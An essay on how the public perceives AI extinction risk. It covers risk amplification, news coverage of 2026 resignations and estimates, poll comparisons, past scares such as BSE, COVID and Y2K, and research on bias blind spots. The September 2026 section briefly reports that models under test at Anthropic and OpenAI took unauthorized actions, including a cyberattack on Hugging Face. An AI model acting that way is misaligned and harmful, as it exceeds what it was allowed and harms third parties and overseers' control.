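They did list some events that might send a strong signal, including the resignation of regulators or corporate officials "in 'conscience'". The public would conclude that the managers were hiding the risks and could not be trusted. Coxon's resignation, 38 years later, seems to fit this prediction. However, Nolan points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings. The list doesn't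 explain why this resignation attracted so much more attention. Nolan notes that this time, people still working at the company publicly agreed.

The other objection is that "amplification" seems to assume a true signal that the stations distort. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one, but they also say that attenuation can lead people to underestimate risks, which makes sense only if there is something to underestimate. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organization, raises the question of whether amplification makes a risk "louder or riskier".

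We can avoid part of this problem by comparing a news report with what the speaker said. If a scientist says 10% and a newspaper prints 20%, the newspaper has amplified the message, whatever the true risk is. But we can't tell from this whether the newspaper made readers' beliefs less accurate, because the scientist's estimate may have been too low.

### Experts as the source of alarm

Concern about extinction from AI began to spread without any accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that people associated AI risk mostly with threats to humanity's existence, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced the association to experts who had taken public positions on the danger.

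This is evidence against the idea that films were the main cause, since the *Terminator* series had been running for 30 years by then. Films may still have made people more receptive to the warnings, and Twitter users are a poor sample of the public. The evidence also doesn't show that the experts were right, and some of them weren't experts on AI. Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that AI could end mankind, was a physicist.

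Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* articles in a 2017 paper and found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown. An argument that the media caused alarm therefore has to account for the reassuring articles too.

The warnings had secondary effects too. People worried about AI helped found new organizations, including OpenAI in 2015. If those organizations have sped up AI development, the alarm may have increased the danger, as the extra reactor restarts did.

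### September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 came after a summer of news about AI risk. Nolan reports that in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. Models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing had also taken unauthorized actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. SmarterArticles reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September.

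Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). OpenAI briefed reporters on its mathematical breakthrough the same day. Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (make it reliably act as people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By 9 September, Hubinger's estimate was in a CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

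Two news headlines changed the claims they reported. Maxwell (2026) mentioned in the first sentence of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low, but the headline left out both this and the words "more than" before "10%", which made his estimate sound smaller. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and changed the date. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but that sentence contains no percentage.

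The change of date matters. If the risk is 10% over ten years and the same every year, the risk from September 2026 to the end of 2030, about 4.3 years, is:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Assuming a constant yearly risk, the headline therefore more than doubled the estimated risk for that period. Chen's article stated Hubinger's estimate correctly below the headline, so only people who read no further would have been misled.

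Other speakers tried to reassure people. On 10 September, Huang suggested at a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear to sell products, asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). His suggestion is about motives and isn't evidence on whether AI could cause extinction, a possibility he had dismissed in July. It also explains Coxon's warning poorly, since Coxon was leaving the company whose products he would have been promoting. Kasperson and colleagues observed that people trust a nuclear industry press release less than an independent scientist, and Huang's interest in selling chips gives people a similar reason to doubt his reassurance.

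President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and later called such fears a hoax. SmarterArticles reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for companies to pace AI progress deliberately, and that the heads of several rival companies endorsed this. Within five days, Americans had heard contradictory messages from some of the most powerful people in technology and politics.

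### Comparing polls before and after

Polls taken before and after these events give different impressions of what they did to public opinion.

| What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
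| AI is likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov); there is at least a moderate risk that it will (Politico) | 53%, October 2025 | 63%, September 2026 |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |

SmarterArticles concludes from the third row that September "did move the numbers". To judge a change like this, we first need the margin of error of the difference between two polls:

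margin of the difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If both Reuters polls had a margin of 3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. The difference between the Yahoo and Politico polls has a margin of only about 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the 10-point rise. But those two polls asked different questions, and wording alone can easily produce a gap of that size. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also amplified the result somewhat by rounding Politico's 63% up to "about two-thirds".

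Even if worry rose on an identical question, that wouldn't show that Coxon and Hubinger caused the rise, because people were also hearing about cyberattacks, job losses and OpenAI's breakthrough. A better test would use a poll that was already under way on 8 September. People interviewed just before and just after Coxon's post would have answered the same questions and heard much the same earlier news. If those interviewed later were clearly more worried, the events of that week would be the likely cause, though not necessarily Coxon's post.

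The averages also don't show the clearest sign so far that Americans are starting to divide politically over extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 but are now 17 points apart. The gap developed over three years, so much of it may have come before September. Trust in different speakers or group loyalty would explain it better than an image that frightens everyone.

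### Changed testimony or distorted recall?

Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 2%. She hears that a senior researcher puts it at 10%, and gives his estimate a quarter of the weight in forming her own:

new estimate = 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

Her estimate has doubled because she has learned what a well-informed person believes, and she may not have imagined any disaster. If many people raised their estimates for the same reason, a poll would show a sharp rise in concern that Pinker might attribute to the availability heuristic.

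People who rely on testimony can still count the same evidence more than once. A man who puts the risk at 10% might think a news report of Hubinger's warning is twice as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should rise to 18%. If he sees the warning in five newspapers and counts each as independent evidence, his estimate rises to 78%, although all five are repeating one person's opinion. Marks's agreement is further evidence, but weaker than an unconnected expert's would be, because he and Hubinger work together and may share the same assumptions.

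Experimenters could separate the effect of testimony from that of vivid recall by changing one part of a warning at a time.

| Test | If people follow the speaker | If vivid examples drive concern |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same words to an expert or to an unqualified stranger | The expert has more effect | Little difference |
| Add frightening pictures to the expert's warning | Little difference | The pictures increase concern |
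| Say afterward that the expert has withdrawn the warning | Concern returns towards its earlier level | Concern stays high because the images still come to mind |
| Give a 10% estimate to people who had said 30% | Their estimates fall | Their estimates stay the same or rise |

The last test needs a comparison group that sees a random 10%, because even irrelevant numbers can influence people. If the expert's 10% influenced people more, the difference would be due to testimony. The irrelevant number and the testimony could both have an effect, and the experiment would then measure how much each contributes.

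Outside the laboratory, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly about their estimates, what they had heard and whom they trusted, and count expert statements separately from dramatic stories and images in the news. SmarterArticles reports that about half of the people in the Politico poll thought the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them. If those people were also more worried, trust might have made the warnings persuasive, or people who were already worried might have found the speakers more believable. To tell which, pollsters would have to measure trust before the next warning.

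## Past verdicts that the public was irrationally afraid

People who think the public is too afraid of AI often point to earlier scares that came to nothing. If experts who called public fear irrational have usually been right, we should take the same charge seriously now. But experts who make this charge are claiming both that the danger is small and that people fear it because of an error in judgment, and past experts were sometimes right about only one of these.

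### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a common example of misplaced fear. According to a commentary that the Canadian think tank IRPP published in the early weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, people are scared of nuclear power even though coal is much more dangerous.

The comparison is correct if we count deaths. Coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, even when the nuclear count includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did.

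Nobody had this record in the 1970s. In 1975, an American study of reactor safety known as the Rasmussen report put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. In a country with 100 reactors, that could mean one accident every two and a half years or one every 250 years. Hansen and Tickner add that the estimate left out human error. Someone who read the report in 1975 could reasonably have been either calm or worried.

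The death rate is also relevant only to people who oppose nuclear power because they fear deadly accidents. Others object to the radioactive waste, distrust the companies and officials in charge, or fear that the technology will help more countries build nuclear weapons. Correct accident figures might change the minds of the first group but would give the second little reason to reconsider. To find out how large each group is, pollsters would have to ask opponents for their reasons and then ask whether they would accept a reactor that could not have an accident.

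Fear also explains less of the American nuclear industry's decline than critics of the public's reaction suggest. By September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and canceled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that halting construction was not an overreaction. But they don't weigh the main reason to think it was one, which is the deaths from the fossil fuels that utilities burned instead.

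### Genetically modified food

Scientists have found little to justify fear of eating genetically modified food. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. Hansen and Tickner list genetically modified organisms among the cases where "the jury is still out". The two judgments don't strictly conflict, because a crop that is safe to eat might still harm the environment.

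Many scientists have blamed public opposition to genetically modified food on ignorance. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) tested a different explanation in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*. In their survey, 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification, and 71% of those opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever its risks and benefits. These absolute opponents felt more disgust at the thought of eating genetically modified food. If they meant what they said, they had not miscalculated a risk, and evidence of safety would not change their minds, though disgust may still be a poor reason for a ban.

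*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (Fernbach et al., 2019) provides better support for the ignorance theory. People who opposed modified food more strongly scored lower on a test of scientific knowledge but thought they understood modified food better. This correlation doesn't show that ignorance caused the opposition. To test that, researchers would have to teach some opponents genetics and see whether their opposition softened. The pattern also did not appear when the researchers asked about climate change, so we can't assume it holds for AI.

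It does suggest caution about Quinnipiac's finding that people who feel well informed about AI worry more, since they may not be well informed.

### Mad cow disease

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was killing Britain's cattle, but the government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that people had probably caught the disease too. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, destroys the brain and is always fatal.

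The official BSE Inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, cleared the government of lying (*Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000). Ministers and officials had believed the risk to humans was remote, and were therefore "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". Some of their statements failed to mention that beef was safe only if the industry followed the precautions against BSE. The public felt betrayed in 1996 and trusted official statements about risk less afterward.

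The reassuring belief that BSE could not kill humans may also have increased the danger. The BSE Inquiry found that many people held this belief, and that it affected how rigorously they carried out measures to protect human health. An inspector who thinks a rule exists only to calm the public has little reason to enforce it strictly.

The worst fears did not come true either. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain would die, according to Prospect, and others feared millions of deaths. By February 2025, 178 people had died, with a peak of 28 deaths in 2000 and none since 2016 (NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025)). Robert Will, one of the scientists who identified the human disease, thinks BSE does not pass easily from cattle to people. Some carriers may still fall ill, because the disease can take decades to develop.

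The 178 deaths amount to about one for every 330,000 people in a population of about 58 million. A mother who stopped buying beef in 1990 was right that it could kill her children, though the chance was tiny. Officials would have been right to call that chance small, but they gave the impression that it was zero. They also could not have known how small it was, since the top of Anderson's later range was more than 2,000 times the bottom.

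### The coronavirus

In February 2020 several writers used research on biases to explain what they saw as excessive fear of the new coronavirus. In *The cognitive biases that make coronavirus seem scarier than it is*, published in the Anchorage Daily News on 1 February, the risk consultant David Ropeik cited the availability heuristic, the fear of unfamiliar risks and the social amplification of risk, and called influenza "a far greater actual threat". Ten days later the psychologist David DeSteno made a similar case in *The New York Times*, drawing partly on his own experiments. Another writer, Ritchie, later called such articles "dreadful misfires", as quoted by the Association for Psychological Science. COVID-19 went on to kill more than a million Americans.

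The best-known example is from Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and co-author of *Nudge*, who wrote in Bloomberg Opinion on 29 February that many people were more scared than they had reason to be. He attributed this to *probability neglect*, the tendency to focus on how frightening an outcome is and ignore how likely it is.

Sunstein cited an experiment in which Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20. Some people were told the chance of this happening was 1%, and others were told it was 99%.

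| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock (median payment) | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 (median payment) | $1 | $18 |

People paid little attention to the probability of the shock, but this doesn't mean that frightened people always overreact. If $10 is a sensible price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, $7 is far too much for avoiding a 1% chance. But if $7 is sensible for the 1% chance, a proportional payment for the 99% chance would be $693, and $10 is far too little. Probability neglect should therefore make people underreact to likely disasters as well as overreact to unlikely ones. We can't tell which they are doing without knowing the probability.

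Sunstein began his column by admitting that "no one can specify the magnitude of the threat". A writer in UnHerd asked how he could then tell that people were exaggerating it. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) also rejects his use of probability neglect to explain reactions to the pandemic.

He may have been right that few Americans were likely to catch the virus that week, but the number of cases could grow very quickly. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million have a virus, and cases double every three days. On the first day, one resident in 10,000 has it. After 30 days, or ten doublings, there are about 100,000 cases, one for every ten residents. Someone who is afraid on the first day may be thinking about the thirtieth. People who worry about AI are often looking ahead in the same way.

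On 26 March Sunstein published a column with the opposite message, *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful* (2020). Changing his mind as the evidence changed was reasonable. But the behavioral scientist Jason Collins complains in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT* (2023) that Sunstein did so without admitting that the first column might have been wrong.

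Sunstein's mistake was to diagnose a bias before anyone knew how large the danger was. It would be unfair to blame him for failing to foresee the pandemic, which was harder to predict than it looks now. Many intelligent people missed the danger, and Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) points out that stock markets did not start to plummet until the middle of March, although investors had money at stake.

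### The year 2000 bug

The dispute over the year 2000 bug (Y2K) is harder to settle. Pinker's best evidence that Y2K was a false alarm is that unprepared countries and businesses had no problems. He compares the programmers who took credit for averting disaster to a seller of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. He also says very few programs both contained the bug and did calculations that depended on the current year.

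*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes failures that testers found in time. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks in one of its car factories to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks stopped recording workers' hours. Thomas led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had an interest in the problem seeming large, but Chrysler's chairman himself described the test.

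The Conversation answers Pinker's point about those who did not prepare by saying that software companies had distributed repairs worldwide. A Russian business that did nothing might have been using a program that an American company had already fixed. Such repairs would have protected users of standard software, but not companies that had written their own and never checked it. A good test would be to compare the number of failures at those companies with the number at similar companies that had made repairs.

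The economist John Quiggin was one of the few who publicly predicted that little would go wrong. In *Y2K*, he recalls that the research firm Gartner expected about 30% of failures to happen before 2000, as computers began to handle later dates. When 1999 passed without serious incidents, he took this as a sign that the new year would be uneventful too. He drew this conclusion in advance, which makes it better evidence than a judgment made in hindsight. He thinks most organizations should have waited for failures and then fixed them, although he accepts that essential systems needed repairs beforehand.

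Both sides can be right about different machines. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three, or 0.4%. Suppose it costs $1,000 to check a controller. Checking them all is worthwhile only if:

0.004 × cost of a failure > $1,000

A failure would have to cost more than $250,000. A production line that undercooks food might well cost that much, but an office microwave with the wrong date would not. So the programmer who fixed the production line remembers the work as preventing a disaster, while the manager who had to check the microwave remembers it as a response to panic.

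Quiggin says that almost no one seriously studied whether the repairs were worth the cost. Australia spent $12 billion on them, and its Senate produced a five-page report afterward. A longer American report praised the repairs but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait. Pinker can therefore say that people exaggerated the threat, but not that it was barely real.

### Why prevention looks like a false alarm

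A prevented disaster can look like a false alarm, because nothing happens in either case. Thomas describes a rare case in which we can see what happened both with and without prevention. On 31 December 1996, the control system at an aluminum plant shut down because its software couldn't handle the last day of a leap year. The shutdown damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its operators had heard about the failure and took manual control. Someone who knew only about the Tasmanian plant might have thought its operators had overreacted.

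Bayes' rule shows how little we learn when nothing happens after a large effort at prevention. Suppose we think a threat is equally likely to be serious or harmless, and that a harmless threat never causes a disaster.

| | Chance of no disaster if the threat is serious | Our estimate that it was serious, after no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepared | 10% | 9% |
| People prepared well | 95% | 49% |

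A quiet New Year's Day would be strong evidence of a false alarm if nobody had prepared, but after thorough preparation it is almost no evidence of one. It doesn't show that the preparation worked either, which is the point of Pinker's joke about elephants.

To tell prevention from a false alarm, we need evidence from tests, from places that took no precautions, or from measurements of the hazard itself. Pinker counts the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with, and in that case scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and the chemicals that caused it. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, it will be hard to tell whether the slowdown prevented one, as it was with Y2K. Records of what unrestricted systems did in controlled tests would help.

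### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner made the most systematic attempt to count false alarms, first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Many came from a few books and reports that criticized regulation, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

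A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk didn't exist. Four cases met both conditions. The table shows the number of cases in each category.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
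| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. But they examined whether regulators had overreacted, not whether the public had. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so parents who refused the vaccine for fear of autism were mistaken. The only reason this case isn't one of the four false alarms is that health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

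The share of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how we treat the unregulated and undecided cases. It is 13% if we count only the four false alarms and the 28 real risks, 35% if we also count all 11 unregulated alarms as false, and 63% if the 32 undecided cases all turn out to be harmless too.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the researchers were too quick to call a risk real. He says they sometimes did so because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions, or because a study had found a correlation that might not be causal. By such criteria, a risk that doesn't exist can count as real. The researchers may also have erred in the other direction, because they listed BSE and its human form as undecided although the inquiry had called the link clearly established.

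A decision to act on a threat can be reasonable even if the threat never arrives. In 1976 a new swine flu made 12 soldiers ill at an American army base and killed one. It resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the program over a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths.

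The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, and we ignore its side effects, the program was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5% ($135 million divided by $3.9 billion). Hansen and Tickner say it isn't obvious even now that the decision was wrong.

### What a fair sample would look like

The table compares the verdicts with what we know now.

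| Fear | Verdict that it was excessive | What we know now |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Nuclear power is much safer than coal | Right about deaths, but no answer to objections about waste, trust or weapons |
| Eating modified food | The food is safe and opponents are ignorant | Right about safety so far; ignorance is only part of the explanation |
| BSE | The risk to humans is remote | Wrong to imply that people couldn't catch it; right that each person's risk was small |
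| MMR vaccine | The link to autism is a scare story | Right |
| Coronavirus | People exaggerate their personal risk | Wrong about the danger to come |
| Y2K | The panic was a delusion | Partly right, but repairs did prevent some failures |

We can't use this table to estimate how often such verdicts are right. It lists famous cases, and people remember a verdict mostly when it was badly wrong or when the fear now looks silly. Someone could also make experts look worse by adding more diseases that officials played down, or better by adding more food scares.

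Judgments of how behavioral scientists did on the coronavirus depend heavily on which of their statements a critic scores. Collins describes a 2023 review in *Nature* of 19 recommendations that behavioral scientists had made in an April 2020 paper. Reviewers found evidence on 18 of them, and it supported 16. Sunstein co-authored both the paper and the review. A critic who scored only the newspaper articles from February would have reached a very different conclusion about the field.

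Allan Mazur, a sociologist, came closer to a fair sample by using a list that an earlier researcher had made. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, the list covered 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971, and Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that the media publicized heavily or exaggerated were no more likely to be false than those they reported routinely.

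Even if we treat the 31 cases as a random sample, the share of valid warnings could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. Mazur also scored the warnings, not the experts who dismissed them.

To score the experts, researchers could search newspapers from 1970 to 2010 for every article in which a named expert called a public fear of a technology excessive, then pick 200 at random. They would write down exactly what each expert had claimed, because "the risk is small" can be true when "there is no risk" is false. People who did not know what the expert had said would judge how dangerous the technology had turned out to be. The researchers would need to keep undecided cases in the total and record what people had done to prevent the harm.

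The researchers would also need a second sample of fears that no expert had dismissed. Suppose 60% of the dismissed fears proved unfounded. If 60% of the other fears did too, the experts were no better than chance at picking out unfounded fears. They would have shown some skill if only 30% of the other fears had proved unfounded.

A success rate would still count every mistake equally. An expert who correctly dismisses nine food scares and wrongly dismisses one pandemic is right 90% of the time, but anyone who followed all ten verdicts might have been safer ignoring them. The same problem would arise with AI, where wrongly dismissing a warning could lead to far more deaths than a mistake about any of the fears in the table.

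## Whether charges of bias are made selectively

Experts who called a public fear irrational were sometimes right about the danger but wrong about the psychology behind the fear. They may also have accused people of bias selectively. Kelly's account of bias predicts that people will see bias mainly in those who disagree with them, and psychologists have tested several parts of this prediction.

### Seeing bias in other people

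In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students, calling them "tendencies" or "effects" to avoid sounding critical. One bias was taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

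Stanford students might really be less biased than most Americans, but a smaller gap remained when another class compared themselves with their own classmates. They rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. But they thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are faults that people notice in themselves. Pronin and colleagues think people miss their own biases partly because a bias is harder to notice while it is operating.

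In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people do this, and asked how objective measures would compare with their answers. Only 19 of the 79 thought the measures would be less flattering. Many of the other 60 may have been right, since about half of all students are better than the typical one, but they made up about two thirds of the 91, which is probably too many for all of them to be right.

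Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a test that covers 14 biases. Of 661 Americans, 85.2% consistently rated the average American as more biased than themselves, and only one consistently did the reverse. The scores had a reliability of 0.84, far above the 0.35 that Berthet found for the sunk cost fallacy, but had little or no relation to how well people made decisions. So if Pinker's critics feel less biased than Pinker, or he feels less biased than they are, the feeling is almost no evidence of who reasons better. People with larger blind spots also gave less weight to advice and gained less from training against another bias.

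These surveys compared people with their peers or the average American, not with their opponents. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found in *When disagreement gets ugly* that people who disagree see each other as biased, which leads them to act in ways that escalate the conflict. The escalation gives each side more reason to think the other is biased, a cycle the researchers call a "bias-perception conflict spiral".

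### Judging a study by its conclusion

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 Stanford students two invented studies of capital punishment, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Half the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states, and the researchers varied which method led to which conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online. The table shows how convincing people found each study, on a scale from −8 to 8.

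| | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, repeat | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, both times. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how this happens and found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker.

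A second famous result of the 1979 experiment has not held up. Lord's team relied on students' own reports that reading both studies had made their opinions more extreme. No replication that measured opinions before and after has found this polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Someone who calls a report on AI risk unconvincing may still be slightly persuaded by it.

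It can be reasonable to trust a study less because its findings are surprising, just as it can be to trust a speaker less for saying something implausible. But it is a mistake to then treat the study's supposed weakness as new support for the original opinion, because that counts the same grounds twice.

### One heuristic, two predictions

Anyone who wants to explain away an opinion about AI can choose from many biases, and some of them work against either side. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, use the availability heuristic to predict both too much fear and too little. They suggest that people may think AI is more dangerous if they have just watched a film about killer robots or see many headlines about extinction. A cheerful film about AI, or companies' repeated assurances that their products are safe, could have the opposite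 effect. People may also underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember an extinction.

These predictions are compatible because each applies under different conditions. The problem arises when a commentator chooses an explanation only after observing the public's reaction, citing the films if people are alarmed or the missing memory if they are calm. Both conditions apply to most people, who have seen the films, headlines and advertisements and have no memory of an extinction. Observing either alarm or calm therefore doesn't support a theory that allows for both equally.

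The theory explains nothing unless it specifies in advance which examples will come to mind, for whom, and whether they will raise or lower concern. For instance, a researcher could predict that 60% of people whose first thought about AI is a hostile robot will call it very dangerous, compared with 40% of everyone else. A survey could then show that the prediction was wrong. The closest existing test counted against the idea that films shape views of AI, since Americans who first thought of science fiction supported AI about as much as other people did.

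Films show how much depends on the details. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries, so that something that happened in a film seems likely to happen again. But when he lists reasons why people fail to act on extinction risks, he includes films in which "the world ends up being saved". Both could be true of the same viewer. Suppose that before seeing such a film, a man gives AI a 5% chance of attacking humanity and a 50% chance of winning if it does. Afterward he thinks an attack more likely, at 20%, but gives AI only a 10% chance of winning:

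before: 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

after: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

The film has made him four times as likely to expect an attack but slightly less worried about extinction. An interviewer who asked about only one of these risks would conclude that fiction had alarmed him or reassured him, depending on which one.

Both sides can also cite the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it contains. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in the early 1980s in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher chance to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, although the extra event can only make the story less likely. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*,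 reads Pinker's remarks about imaginable scenarios as a warning about this fallacy, so even sympathetic readers may disagree about which bias he meant.

Yudkowsky also applies the conjunction fallacy to reassurance. When safety depends on five separate safeguards all working, describing each one can make the promise of safety sound more reliable than it is. He adds that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is only 48% (0.9⁷). If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷).

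The direction of the error therefore depends on how we describe an AI catastrophe. People will tend to overestimate the risk if AI would have to become extremely capable, adopt a harmful goal, escape control and defeat every attempt to stop it, and to underestimate the risk if any one of many accidents or misuses would be enough. Each additional way for things to go wrong makes a disaster more likely, so people's estimates should rise as they imagine more of them. Pinker complains about this rise, but by Yudkowsky's account it is too small. We would have to study AI itself to settle which description is better.

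### The exchange over Pinker

After Pinker attributed other people's fear to availability and negativity bias, his critics attributed his calm to bias too. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum accused him of normalcy bias over biological weapons. A comment below it suggested that Pinker might worry more about nuclear war than about other threats because of the availability heuristic, since nuclear weapons have a history. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) wrote that Pinker appeals to readers because we all need reassurance.

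In January 2019 Torres, who studied existential risk, attacked Pinker's book in Salon. Pinker answered in a letter published on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He began with Torres's motive, writing that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning people about AI and that the book threatened it. The same reasoning would discount Pinker's reply, since he had a book to defend. He also objected to Torres calling his position "denialism", a label that is persuasive because of its association with climate change.

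Most of the letter, however, is about the substance. For example, Pinker argues that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, because engineers never design complex technology to pursue one goal at any cost. He also concedes that the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking, which makes people feel that their lives have historical meaning, "doesn't make it wrong". The writer Eric Zencey, whom Pinker had quoted on that seductiveness, made this point to him.

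These examples show that some people in the AI debate make charges of bias selectively, but they don't show how common this is. They come from a few writers, and they are easy to find because people quote quarrels. Roy-Stang and Davies, by contrast, consider errors in both directions, and Alexander looks for biases in his own politics.

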